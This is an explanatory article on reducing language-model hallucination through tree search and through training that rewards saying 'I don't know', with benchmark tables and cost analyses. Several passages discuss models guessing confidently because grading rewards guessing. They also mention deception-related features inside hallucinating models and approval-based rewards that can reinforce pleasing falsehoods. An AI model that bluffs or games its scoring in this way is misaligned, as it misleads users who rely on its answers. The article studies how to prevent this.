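# Training language models to search ahead and to say "I don't know" to reduce hallucination

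## The proposal and its background

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They answer most ordinary factual questions correctly, but they also produce hallucinations, which are false or unsupported claims stated fluently and confidently. A model abstains when it declines to answer, usually with the words "I don't know".

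One proposal for reducing hallucination has the model search ahead as it writes an answer. The model samples several continuations of its text so far, then continuations of those, forming a tree of possible answers. A scorer estimates how likely each branch is to be true. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, then makes the model more likely to give true answers, and to say "I don't know" when no branch is good enough. The trained model should find more of the answers it has the knowledge to give and stop inventing the others.

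### One question from start to finish

An example question is "Who negotiated the purchase of southern Arizona from Mexico?" The answer is James Gadsden, the American minister to Mexico, who signed the treaty in 1853.

A language model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule for choosing the next token. Suppose the reply has reached "The American negotiator was" and the policy gives "Nicholas" a 45% probability and "James" 35%. "Nicholas" is plausible because Nicholas Trist negotiated the 1848 treaty that ended the Mexican–American War. But if it is the wrong name here, plain sampling cannot go back and delete it.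 The most likely continuation is "Trist", followed by a few sentences about Trist's mission, each reasonable given the one before. Researchers call this snowballing. Models that reason at length before answering can write a correction, but they first have to detect the mistake.

Branching lets the system explore several answers before committing to one. The system returns to the start of the reply and samples, say, eight complete continuations, called rollouts. Three of the eight answer with Gadsden (one after first recalling the phrase "Gadsden Purchase"), four answer with Trist, and one ends in "I don't know". A deeper tree would branch again partway through each reply.

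A scorer then rates each branch. During training, the scorer can be an answer key. A model in everyday use has no key, so it needs a weaker scorer, such as a web search, a second model that grades answers, or the amount of agreement among the branches. Trist would win here on agreement alone, four to three. If a branch scores above some threshold, the system gives that branch's answer. Otherwise it abstains.

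Training turns these verdicts into numbers called rewards: for instance +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. A common way to learn from them is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for one question and compares each with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

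Here A_i is the advantage of rollout i, r_i is its reward, G is the number of rollouts, and "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The eight rewards above average −0.125, so each Gadsden rollout gets an advantage of +1.21, each Trist rollout gets −0.94, and the abstention gets +0.13. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. The abstention became more likely only because the group's average reward was negative. If six of the eight rollouts had named Gadsden, the same "I don't know" would have fallen below the average and become less likely.

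### Missing facts and facts that fail to surface

Search can help with the Gadsden question because the model has learned the fact and some branches reach it. Search does not help with every question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. More branches would only have produced more dates, so the model should say "I don't know" to this question.

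A 2026 forum post, *Paper close reading*, demonstrates the difference on a small scale. Its author put two questions from the Kalai paper to a later DeepSeek chat model. Asked for the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", the model answered 3 in its default mode and 1, correctly, in its reasoning mode. Asked for the birthday, it gave false dates in both modes, more elaborately in the reasoning mode. The extra computation helped only with the answer that the model could work out. These were a few informal trials, and counting letters is closer to calculation than to recall, so they illustrate the distinction more than they establish it. When the author explicitly gave the model the option of saying that it did not know the birthday, it did so in both modes, so it evidently had some ability to recognize that it lacked the fact.

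When a model lacks a fact, it may state a falsehood instead. Kalai and colleagues trace this to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. They prove that pretraining leads to errors even if the text contains none. Their proof uses the model to classify statements, half of them true and half random falsehoods, by accepting those to which it gives a probability above a certain cutoff. The model's error rate when generating text is at least roughly twice its error rate on this test, provided it is reasonably calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match real frequencies. A model can't recognise a correct birthday that it has never seen, so it must also make errors when generating such birthdays. For arbitrary facts like these, the error rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the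 birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Capital cities appear often in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong.

That result applies to models before any further training. In *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, OpenAI says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. It also says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions cannot be answered however well a model searches or reasons.

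The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that searching ahead will cure hallucination. It attributes errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language, rather than to unlucky openings such as "Adam Kalai was born on", which the model cannot complete truthfully. Human speakers, it points out, also produce one word at a time. The paper's explanation is surely right for unrecorded birthdays, since no choice of opening words would supply the date. But it does not rule out errors of the Trist kind, because the theorem gives only a lower bound on the error rate, and for facts that appear often in the training data that bound is too low to matter.

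The same team, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They note that models have been notorious for making up references to books and articles, even though such references usually appear in several places. They suggest this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Search can help more with these references than with birthdays, if at least some branches reach the stored title.

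### Why grading pays a model to guess

After pretraining, developers put models through further stages, together called post-training, partly to remove hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues explain why some hallucinations remain by comparing models to students in an exam. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and a blank earn nothing, a student who is unsure should always write something. Similarly, if two models have identical knowledge but one admits when it is unsure and the other guesses, the one that guesses gets the higher score. In the revised paper, they prove more generally that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever a test-taker believes about the right answer.

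The GRPO formula turns this into a training problem. Suppose a model produces seven dates and one "I don't know" for the birthday question, and grading gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If all seven dates are wrong, every rollout scores 0 and the model learns nothing. If one date happens to be right, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven, including the abstention, get −0.38. If the rewards are instead +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and all seven dates are wrong, the abstention gets +2.65.

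The Astral Codex Ten essay *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* places the incentive to guess earlier, in pretraining, arguing that over trillions of predictions even wild guesses are sometimes right and wrong ones carry no penalty. This is a little imprecise, because pretraining does penalise a model for putting too much probability on the wrong token, which is why pretrained models are fairly well calibrated. But a calibrated model that spreads its probability over 365 dates still outputs one of them when it has to write a date. More important for the proposal, the essay reports that researchers who look inside a hallucinating model find active features related to deception. If that holds widely, the model carries a signal that it is guessing, and training could teach it to act on that signal.

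Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, from four leaderboards and found that nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The nine include multiple-choice science questions (GPQA), software repairs (SWE-bench) and the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam. The exception is WildBench, in which a grading model scores replies to real user requests out of 10. There, "I don't know" might score only 3 or 4 because it is unhelpful, while a fair reply with some hallucinations might score 5 or 6. Some tests do reward abstention, but they seldom appear on the leaderboards that developers watch.

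The effect shows up in OpenAI's own models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts o4-mini first. When Kalai and colleagues added an instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers would count, GPT-5-mini correctly answered some questions it had abstained on before, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%.

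The revised paper also tests a procedure that resembles a very small version of the proposal, with two branches, agreement as the scorer, and no training. The model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer; otherwise, it abstains. The team ran this procedure on SimpleQA in February 2026 with four models that were then at the frontier. In the table, accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, and the net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

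| Model | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, with check | Net score, one answer | Net score, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered accuracy but raised the net score for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. To remedy this, Kalai and colleagues favour stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high. With the rule stated, versions of the check beat the single answer at every penalty they tried, including zero. The models were still overconfident. When the penalty for an error was three or nine points, all four scored below zero without the check, worse than a program that always wrote "I don't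 know".

*Paper close reading*, which covers only the abstract and introduction of the 2025 version, raises objections that still apply after the revision. If developers train for benchmark scores, it is unclear why the leading closed models have come to hallucinate less while their scores kept climbing. It reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both recognised that they did not know Kalai's birthday. Similarly, OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its caution lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA. The incentive therefore seems to slow developers' progress on hallucination rather than prevent it. The 2026 paper's statement that lower accuracy "impedes adoption" fits that reading better than the 2025 paper's description of an epidemic.

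The other objection is that human raters and reward models (models trained to score answers) have limited knowledge and can accept a plausible falsehood. Training then reinforces the falsehood, perhaps even where the model had the right answer available. Allowing "I don't know" doesn't address this. The proposal depends heavily on its scorer, so it has the same problem. If the scorer accepts Trist as correct, training will reinforce that error in the model.

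### Where the combined idea came from

The combination of search and abstention seems to have no single inventor. Abstention is the older part. Kalai and colleagues cite C. K. Chow's 1970 work on pattern recognition for the practice of penalising errors so that a system declines doubtful cases. Search comes more from game-playing programs, and it reached language models through methods such as tree of thoughts (2023), in which a model explores and rates partial solutions.

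People on discussion forums have suggested other parts of the proposal. Developers already sample thousands of reasoning attempts per problem and check the final answers. One informal suggestion is to train the model on the attempts that ended in "I don't know" when no attempt succeeds. This would take little extra computation, but it fails on questions that a model can answer correctly by luck. A model that guesses a birthday at random 365 times has about a 63% chance of being right at least once, and with thousands of attempts it almost certainly will be. The rule would have to depend on how often the attempts succeed. In training on mathematics and code, pages of nonsense and an admission of defeat both earn zero. Some forum users argue that nonsense should score lower, for example through a penalty on the length of wrong answers.

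The forum post *Proposal* covers only the search part. It would replace reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings, with Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that tries out many continuations and spends more effort on the promising ones. The search runs over whole conversations. A "raw" model, one not trained for chat, simulates both the user and the agent and estimates the score the user would give at the end. The post aimed to give safety researchers an agent whose goal is easy to state. The proposal includes no option to abstain, and the score reflects a person's approval, which a pleasing falsehood can also win. In the discussion of the post, one participant doubted that Monte Carlo tree search was the right algorithm, and another remarked that the method needs so many samples that it would work best with a small model.

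## Searching a tree of continuations before answering

A system can search while it answers without any change to the model or extra training. The model writes all the text, and a separate procedure decides which continuations to extend, which to drop and which one to return. Each question then takes tens or hundreds of calls to the model instead of one.

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early version of the idea. It divides a solution into "thoughts", pieces of text such as one equation or one paragraph of a plan. At each step the model proposes several next thoughts, and the same model is then prompted to rate how promising each partial solution looks. Breadth-first search keeps the few best partial solutions at every step and extends them all. Depth-first search follows the most promising one to its end, going back a step when the rating falls too low.

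The main test was the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). GPT-4 solved 4% of 100 hard games when it wrote out its reasoning in a single pass, a method called chain of thought. It solved 74% when it searched a tree, keeping the five best partial solutions at each step. About 60% of the single-pass attempts had already failed after the first step, or the first three words (such as "4 + 9"). This resembles the Trist example, in which one early name makes everything after it go wrong.

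Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. Taking the most common answer from 100 chains of thought solved only 9% of the games, and even picking a correct chain whenever the 100 included one would have solved 49%. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), the tree search visited about 70 nodes per game with four model calls at each. That makes roughly 280 short calls, comparable in computation to 100 longer chains.

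But the Game of 24 is a puzzle that requires no factual recall. The question contains everything the model needs, and a quick calculation often exposes a dead end. For example, if the numbers left are 1, 2 and 3, they are too small to make 24. The model has no comparable way to check a factual claim it has written, such as "The American negotiator was Nicholas Trist."

### Monte Carlo tree search

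Tree of thoughts rates a partial solution when it first appears, then keeps or drops it. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) returns to the same branches many times and revises its estimates of their value. Each round of MCTS has four stages: selection, expansion, evaluation and backpropagation.

In the selection stage, the search starts from the question and walks down the tree, taking the child with the highest priority at each fork, until it reaches a node that it has not yet extended. A common formula for the priority is UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees):

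$$\text{UCT}(s) = V(s) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(p)}{N(s)}}$$

V(s) is the average score of node s so far, N(s) is the number of times the search has visited it, and N(p) is the number of visits to its parent. The square root is larger for nodes with fewer visits, and the constant w sets how much the search favours these nodes over those that already score well.

Suppose the search has made ten visits to three possible opening sentences for the Gadsden question, with scores between 0 and 1 and w = 0.4:

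| Opening sentence | Visits | Average score | UCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The American negotiator was Nicholas Trist." | 6 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| "The treaty settled a border dispute." | 3 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| "The United States bought the land in 1853." | 1 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

The search selects the sentence about 1853, which has the lowest average but only one visit, so that average is unreliable. In the expansion stage, the model writes possible next sentences from there, including "The deal is called the Gadsden Purchase." In the evaluation stage, the model completes the reply several times from that point, and a scorer rates the results. Suppose the ratings average 0.90. Backpropagation then uses this score to update the sentences earlier in the path. The sentence about 1853 now has two visits and an average of 0.60. Its UCT rises to 1.04, so the next round selects it again. After a fixed number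 of rounds, the system outputs the path with the best scores or the most visits.

The search found the fact here because it explored a weak-looking opening further and because the scorer rated Gadsden above Trist.

### Tokens, sentences and reasoning steps

The designer of a search has to decide how much text one node holds. If a node is a token, the tree can branch exactly where the error occurs, such as between "Nicholas" and "James" after "The American negotiator was". But even a short reply is then dozens of levels deep, and the scorer has to judge unfinished sentences. If a node is a sentence, the tree is shallower and the scorer has a complete claim to assess, but the search must accept or reject the whole sentence. A node can also be a reasoning step, which suits questions that break into parts, such as finding out who won an award and then which film that person made.

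The largest possible node is an entire answer. In best-of-N sampling, the system samples N complete answers and returns the one that a scorer rates highest. The 2024 paper *Scaling of Search and Learning* classes this as a tree search over whole solutions. Best-of-N is the natural baseline for any deeper tree because it uses the same model and scorer without branching partway through an answer.

In their August 2026 survey, *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues describe node size as a trade-off. Small nodes allow more flexible guidance but increase the number of branches and the computation needed, while large nodes keep the tree small but make the feedback less precise. Yao and colleagues thought a single token was usually too small for a model to evaluate, but one of the first systems to use tree search against hallucination worked token by token.

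### KCTS: checking each token against a document

Choi, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *KCTS*, gave a model a reference text along with its task and used MCTS to keep the output faithful to that text. The name stands for knowledge-constrained tree search. Their selection formula is a relative of UCT called PUCT:

$$\text{PUCT}(i) = \frac{V(s_i)}{n_i} + c\,P(s_i)\,\frac{\sqrt{N_i}}{1+n_i}$$

The first term is again the average score of token i over its n visits. N is the number of visits to its parent, and c serves the same purpose as w. The new element is P, the probability the language model gives to the token. It steers the search away from tokens that would make poor English, even if they match the document well.

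KCTS saves computation by evaluating each node without finishing the text. A classifier reads the unfinished text and predicts whether the finished version will be grounded, meaning supported by the reference. Such a classifier is hard to train because groundedness is a property of complete statements. One earlier method cut training examples at random points and kept the full example's label, so a harmless opening could be labeled "hallucinated" because of something after the cut. Another labeled every token in a hallucinated reply as hallucinated. Choi and colleagues label each token 1 until the first hallucinated token and 0 from there on, and call this reward inflection point approximation (RIPA).

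No hand-labelled data of this kind existed, so they made their own. In some examples, they swapped the reference text for an unrelated one and labelled the entire reply 0. In others, they also cut the reply at a random point, had a model complete it using highly random sampling to encourage invention, and labelled only the completion 0.

They tested KCTS with Flan-T5 XL, an open model with 3 billion parameters. The two tasks were conversation based on a Wikipedia passage (the Wizard of Wikipedia dataset) and summarising news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They tried both an older classifier and their own, each with and without a tree, so the results show how much the tree contributed. At each step, the methods without a tree only reweight the candidates for the next token by the classifier's score. Both columns give scores out of 100 from automatic evaluators.

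| Method | Dialogue: groundedness | Summaries: factual consistency |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 75.7 | 64.6 |
| Older classifier, no tree | 83.5 | 71.4 |
| Older classifier, tree search | 83.9 | 71.3 |
| RIPA classifier, no tree | 87.9 | 85.1 |
| RIPA classifier, tree search (KCTS) | 91.8 | 85.4 |

Most of the improvement came from the classifier. The tree search added about four points in dialogue with the better classifier, and almost nothing in the other three comparisons. KCTS also lowered the dialogue's naturalness score from 71.7 without guidance to 62.3.

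Human ratings were consistent with the automatic ones, though two of the three raters were authors of the paper. On a three-point scale, groundedness in 100 dialogues rose from 1.95 without guidance to 2.37 with KCTS. The older classifier, used without a tree, scored 2.19, and ChatGPT, a much larger model used without search, scored 2.62. On 50 summaries, KCTS scored slightly higher than ChatGPT, 2.97 to 2.93.

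In a side experiment directly relevant to snowballing, Choi and colleagues applied the search only to the first few tokens of a reply and let the model finish alone. Guiding five tokens raised groundedness in dialogue from 75.7 to 85.9, and guiding 32 gave the full 91.8. A good start evidently carries over into the rest of the reply, so a system that can do only limited search should do most of it near the beginning.

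The search runs many simulations for every token, and each simulation needs one pass of the model and one of the classifier. The KCTS experiments also supplied the correct reference passage each time, so they show that search can keep a model's answers consistent with a document, but not that it can help a model recall facts from memory. In more recent work, such as *Self-Correcting RAG* (2026), the search can also retrieve documents. Each step of its MCTS either continues the answer or, when the text so far looks uncertain, retrieves another document. The search is guided by a check on whether the documents support the text.

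### HaluSearch: answering from memory

*Think More, Hallucinate Less* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses the harder case in which the model gets no document. Its system, HaluSearch, treats each sentence as a node. In every round, it selects a node by UCT, samples 10 possible next sentences and completes the reply five times from each. A reward model then scores the completed replies. The search stops after 20 rounds, or earlier if a finished answer scores above a set threshold, and the system outputs the path with the best scores.

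The reward model rates the risk of hallucination from 1 (none) to 5 (very high), so the search favors low ratings. One example is the question "Were unicorns easily caught in medieval times?" The opening "No, unicorns were not easily caught in medieval times" got a 3, since the answer could still go on to describe unicorns as real animals. "Unicorns were mythical creatures in medieval times" got a 1, and the search continued from it to the answer that unicorns don't exist.

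Cheng and colleagues tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B, on three English and three Chinese sets of factual questions. They used GPT-4 as the reward model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Best of 20" samples 20 complete replies and uses a reward model to pick one.

| Question set | Llama: one answer | Llama: best of 20 | Llama: tree | Qwen: one answer | Qwen: best of 20 | Qwen: tree |
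|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval-QA | 35.6 | 37.8 | 45.4 | 34.0 | 39.0 | 43.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 24.5 | 43.5 | 47.5 | 26.5 | 37.5 | 45.1 |
| SimpleQA | 3.0 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 12.5 |
| HalluQA | 8.3 | 12.6 | 16.5 | 32.0 | 35.4 | 43.7 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 15.5 | 29.0 | 30.5 | 28.5 | 35.0 | 36.0 |
| ChineseFactEval | 29.6 | 35.6 | 40.8 | 56.0 | 64.0 | 70.4 |

Tree search won all twelve comparisons. Its lead over best of 20 ranges from 1 point to more than 8, and on the Chinese version of SimpleQA the lead is small enough to be due to chance. On the English SimpleQA, which covers obscure facts, tree search roughly doubled or tripled the accuracy of a single answer but still left about nine questions in ten without a correct answer. This would be expected if these small models never learned most of the facts. HaluSearch has no rule for abstaining, so it returns the best branch even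 when all of them score badly. The results include only accuracy, which does not separate false answers from refusals.

GPT-4 is much stronger than the two models it was scoring, so some of the gain may have come from its knowledge of the answers, which could have guided its choice of branch. Cheng and colleagues addressed this by training scorers from the same small models that write the answers. GPT-4 graded sample replies against the correct answer, and the small model learned to predict those grades without access to the answer. In one version, the model writes a short critique before giving its score. With this scorer, Llama reached 46.2% on HaluEval-QA and 50.0% on TruthfulQA, slightly better than with GPT-4. However, the scorer had been trained on other questions from those same two datasets. On SimpleQA, which contributed no training questions, Qwen fell from 12.5% with GPT-4 to 8.5%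 with the critique and 6.5% without it. So a small model can guide its own search, but the evidence is weaker on unfamiliar kinds of question.

Running the search on every question took an average of 53.3 seconds per question and gave 42.6% accuracy on HaluEval-QA. To cut this time, Cheng and colleagues trained another model to switch between "fast" and "slow" generation. It first decides whether a question needs a search. During a search, it decides at each node whether to write one next sentence or sample several. When the model used slow generation only for the riskiest cases, the average time fell to 25.4 seconds and accuracy fell to 37.6%. That accuracy is only two points above that of a single answer from Llama, and about level with best of 20 in the main experiment.

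### Science questions and questions in several steps

Two other studies connect tree search with hallucination, but their comparisons are weaker. In *Prompt-Based Monte Carlo Tree Search for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Models*, Duan and Wang (2025) adjusted MCTS to explore less as visits accumulate and to choose between greedy and random simulation based on the length of the question. Their system averaged 65.6 on four parts of SciEval, a set of science questions, against 62.3 for an earlier tree search, but it did worse than the earlier search on two of the four parts. They ran their system on GLM-4-flash, but copied the scores for the other methods from a paper that used GPT-3.5 Turbo, and they give no score for GLM-4-flash without search. They also didn't measure hallucination, so the study tells us almost nothing about whether search reduces it.

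*STOC-TOT* (Bi, Hajialigol and colleagues, 2025) builds trees of sub-questions for questions that need more than one fact. One example question is which film paired Chris Tucker with the actor who won an honorary Oscar in 2016. In one branch, the first sub-question is who received the award (Jackie Chan), and the second is which film he made with Tucker (*Rush Hour*). The model estimates the probability that each step leads toward the correct answer. The system multiplies these estimates along each path and returns the answer at the end of the most probable one. It also restricts the answer to words in the question or in the supplied evidence, which mixes relevant and irrelevant passages.

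With GPT-4, the method answered 62% of 200 HotpotQA questions exactly right, against 52% for chain of thought and 55% for a version of tree of thoughts. Without the restriction on words it got 59.5%, so most of the gain came from the tree and its probability estimates. The smallest models hardly benefited. Llama 2 13B went from 30.5% with chain of thought to 31.0%, and Llama 3 8B from 32.5% to 33.0%. Bi and colleagues used sensible baselines, but none uses the same amount of computation on repeated independent attempts.

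### Trees against repeated sampling

A search makes many calls to a model, and extra calls usually improve accuracy however a system uses them. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) illustrates this problem with Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer. Three rounds take seven calls, so the fair comparison is with the most common answer among seven independent attempts. Repeating this for different numbers of attempts gives a curve of accuracy against compute, and a method is worth its compute only if it scores above the curve. With the same number of tokens, Self-Refine and a similar method called Reflexion were both less accurate than repeated sampling in models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

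None of the hallucination studies above makes this comparison. Choi and colleagues did not try sampling several whole replies and keeping the one their classifier scored highest. HaluSearch comes closest, but it used far more completions than the methods it was compared with. It generated five completions for each of ten sentences, which makes 50 per round and up to 1,000 over 20 rounds, while best-of-N and the majority vote had 20. A fair test would compare HaluSearch with the best of 1,000 replies, chosen by the same scorer. Without that test, nobody can tell how much of HaluSearch's lead comes from the tree. Cheng and colleagues found that larger trees brought diminishing improvements. The same might be true of larger samples, in which case HaluSearch would keep part of its lead.

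Results from other tasks are mixed. *TreeBoN* (2024) finds that a tree search beats best-of-N with the same number of tokens, but it judged responses by which ones GPT-4 preferred, not by whether they were true. *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested two tree searches on mathematics problems with a fixed token budget. The MCTS method often ran out of tokens before it finished a single answer. On 500 competition problems, it reached an answer, right or wrong, only 26% to 29% of the time with 3,000 tokens per problem, and about 70% of the time with 10,000. The other method merges similar branches. It reached answers sooner, but it discarded so many branches that it used around 2,000 tokens whether it had 3,000 or 10,000 available. Factual answers are usually much shorter than competition proofs, so running out of tokens should be less of a problem for them. Merging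 too many branches could be more of a problem, since "The negotiator was Trist" and "The negotiator was Gadsden" are nearly the same sentence but give different answers.

*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent comparison by cost. The researchers started up to 128 solutions at once, rated the unfinished ones every 2,048 tokens and kept the top three quarters each time. Having the model rate partial solutions together in groups of four beat the best alternative by 10 percentage points on programming problems, at similar dollar cost. On the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, it only tied with a much cheaper signal, the model's own token probabilities. The alternatives also discarded unpromising solutions partway, so the experiment mainly compares ways of guiding a search rather than search with plain sampling. Scoring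 errors often kept even the best version from returning a correct answer that was among its samples.

Wei and colleagues conclude in their survey that search works best where the final answer can be checked reliably, as in mathematics and programming. There, MCTS methods commonly report gains of 10% to 40% over greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Those figures also include the benefit of extra computation, since greedy decoding produces only one answer. For open-ended writing that can't be verified, they find that search usually brings only marginal gains over strong baselines. When the scorer is poor, more search can lower accuracy. In such cases they recommend lighter methods, such as re-ranking a few samples or taking a small majority vote.

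Factual questions fall between these two groups because they have right answers, but a deployed system has no answer key. The survey rates retrieval and knowledge tasks as only partly verifiable and describes their scoring as fragile when it is noisy. The large gains in mathematics are therefore a poor guide to how well search will work on factual questions.

Wei and colleagues also propose a standard way to report costs, because published results often leave out the scorer:

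$$C_{\text{total}} \approx 2P_{\text{policy}}T_{\text{policy}} + 2P_{\text{eval}}T_{\text{eval}} + C_{\text{verify}}$$

For both the writing model and the evaluating model, P is the number of parameters and T is the number of tokens processed. The last term covers outside checks, such as running a program. On this measure, the main HaluSearch experiment used more compute than the size of its 8-billion-parameter writing model suggests, because a far larger model had to read every completion.

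### Branching only where it is needed

Tree search is often 10 to 20 times slower than simpler methods that revise an answer step by step, according to an earlier estimate cited in *Chain-in-Tree* (Li, 2025). It spends much of that time generating alternatives for steps that don't need them. Chain-in-Tree adds a test before each branching point. If the next step looks routine, the system writes one version and continues. Otherwise, it branches as usual.

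Li tried two versions of the test. One asks a model directly whether the step needs branching. The other samples several candidates for the next step, groups those that mean the same, and skips the branching if the largest group holds at least half of the candidates. Asking directly worked better. With Qwen3-32B in all roles, it cut total running time by 77% to 82% on two sets of mathematics problems and changed accuracy by at most one percentage point. Sampling candidates saved less on average, and in its less stable form it made the search slower in 4 of 14 settings because a few problems produced extremely long trees.

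The savings depend on the model that decides when to branch. On the harder problems, Llama 3 8B solved 39% with a full tree search and 34% with a single chain of thought. When Llama also judged directly where to branch, the shortened search solved only 27%, fewer than the single chain. With the larger Qwen model as the judge, it solved 36%. A tree may also add little to a strong model on easy problems. On grade-school mathematics, Qwen3-32B solved 96 of 100 problems with a single chain and 98 with a full search.

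Li tested the method on mathematics and a block-stacking puzzle, not on factual recall. In factual recall, the obvious place to branch is where a name, date or number enters the reply, and most other sentences could go without alternatives. Relying on agreement among samples to find those places would be risky. Suppose eight candidates for the next sentence divide like the eight replies to the Gadsden question, with four for Trist, three for Gadsden and one "I don't know". Trist's group holds exactly half, which meets Li's default threshold, so the system would continue with Trist without branching.

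## Judging which branches are true

Search and training both depend on the scorer, but its errors do more lasting damage in training. Wei and colleagues point out that a score used in search affects only one answer, while a reward changes the model's parameters.

### How false acceptances limit a search

Suppose 20% of the branches for a question are right, and the scorer accepts 90% of the right branches and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 branches, it accepts 18 of the 20 right ones and 16 of the 80 wrong ones, so 18 of the 34 accepted branches, or 53%, are right. Drawing 1,000 branches doesn't raise that percentage, because the numbers of right and wrong branches accepted grow in proportion. If the scorer accepted only 5% of the wrong branches, it would accept 4 of them instead of 16, and 82% of the accepted branches would be right.

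Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that picks at random among the accepted branches and abstains if there are none:

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

S_N is the chance of returning a right answer after N branches, a is the share of branches that are both right and accepted (0.18 here), and s is the share accepted (0.34). As N grows, the bracket approaches 1 and the system approaches the ceiling a/s. The formula gives these outcomes for the two scorers:

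| Branches drawn | 20% false acceptance: right / wrong / abstain | 5% false acceptance: right / wrong / abstain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% / 16% / 66% | 18% / 4% / 78% |
| 10 | 52% / 46% / 2% | 75% / 17% / 8% |
| 100 | 53% / 47% / 0% | 82% / 18% / 0% |

Searching more branches produces more right answers but fewer abstentions. Losing abstentions matters most when the model lacks the fact and every branch is wrong. If a scorer accepts 20% of false answers and all ten branches give false birthdays for Adam Kalai, there is an 89% chance that it accepts at least one. At 5%, the chance is still 40%. A system that searches more branches therefore needs a stricter scorer to keep abstaining when it should. These figures assume that the scorer errs independently on each branch. If several branches give the same false date, it will probably accept all of them or none.

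*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) shows a similar effect in programming, where the scorer was a set of human-written tests that some faulty programs passed. The study sampled up to 200 programs per task and applied a penalty for each faulty program the system accepted. The system solved the easy tasks within a few attempts. Further attempts went to the harder tasks, where a program that passed was more likely to be faulty, so the penalties from extra sampling could outweigh the gains.

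*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) had already tested how accurate a scorer must be for tree search to be worthwhile. CodeLlama, a 13-billion-parameter model, wrote database queries and short programs for grade-school mathematics. The researchers compared a form of Monte Carlo tree search with best-of-N sampling, which they call re-ranking. They first simulated the scorer by computing a score from the correct answer and inverting it at a chosen rate. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when the scorer was right 80% of the time or less, and it pulled ahead only at about 90%.

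Real scorers mostly fell short of that. GPT-4 Turbo ranked a correct query above a wrong one about 76% of the time, though it reached 94% on the mathematics programs. Giving the scorer the outcome of running each query helped greatly, raising GPT-3.5 from 67% to 90% on one of the two query sets. The best results on that set came from using a version of CodeLlama trained to judge queries, which was right 88.5% of the time. With this scorer, re-ranking answered 70.3% of the questions and tree search 67.5%. On the other set, tree search took 266 seconds per question, compared with 16 for re-ranking. In at least half of the cases where re-ranking succeeded and tree search failed, the scorer had ranked a wrong program above a correct one. The search seldom explored anything else once a bad opening got a high score.

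The 90% figure comes from one small model writing code, and Iyengar's later work suggests that no single figure applies generally. Across seven sets of mathematics, science and programming tasks, every fixed rule for dividing computation between sampling and checking lost at least 2.5 percentage points in some setting. Choosing the division based on the scorer's errors on a small labelled sample came within 0.8 points of the best division. The work covers repeated sampling rather than trees, but a tree's designer could also measure the scorer's errors before deciding how far to branch.

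### Matching a known answer

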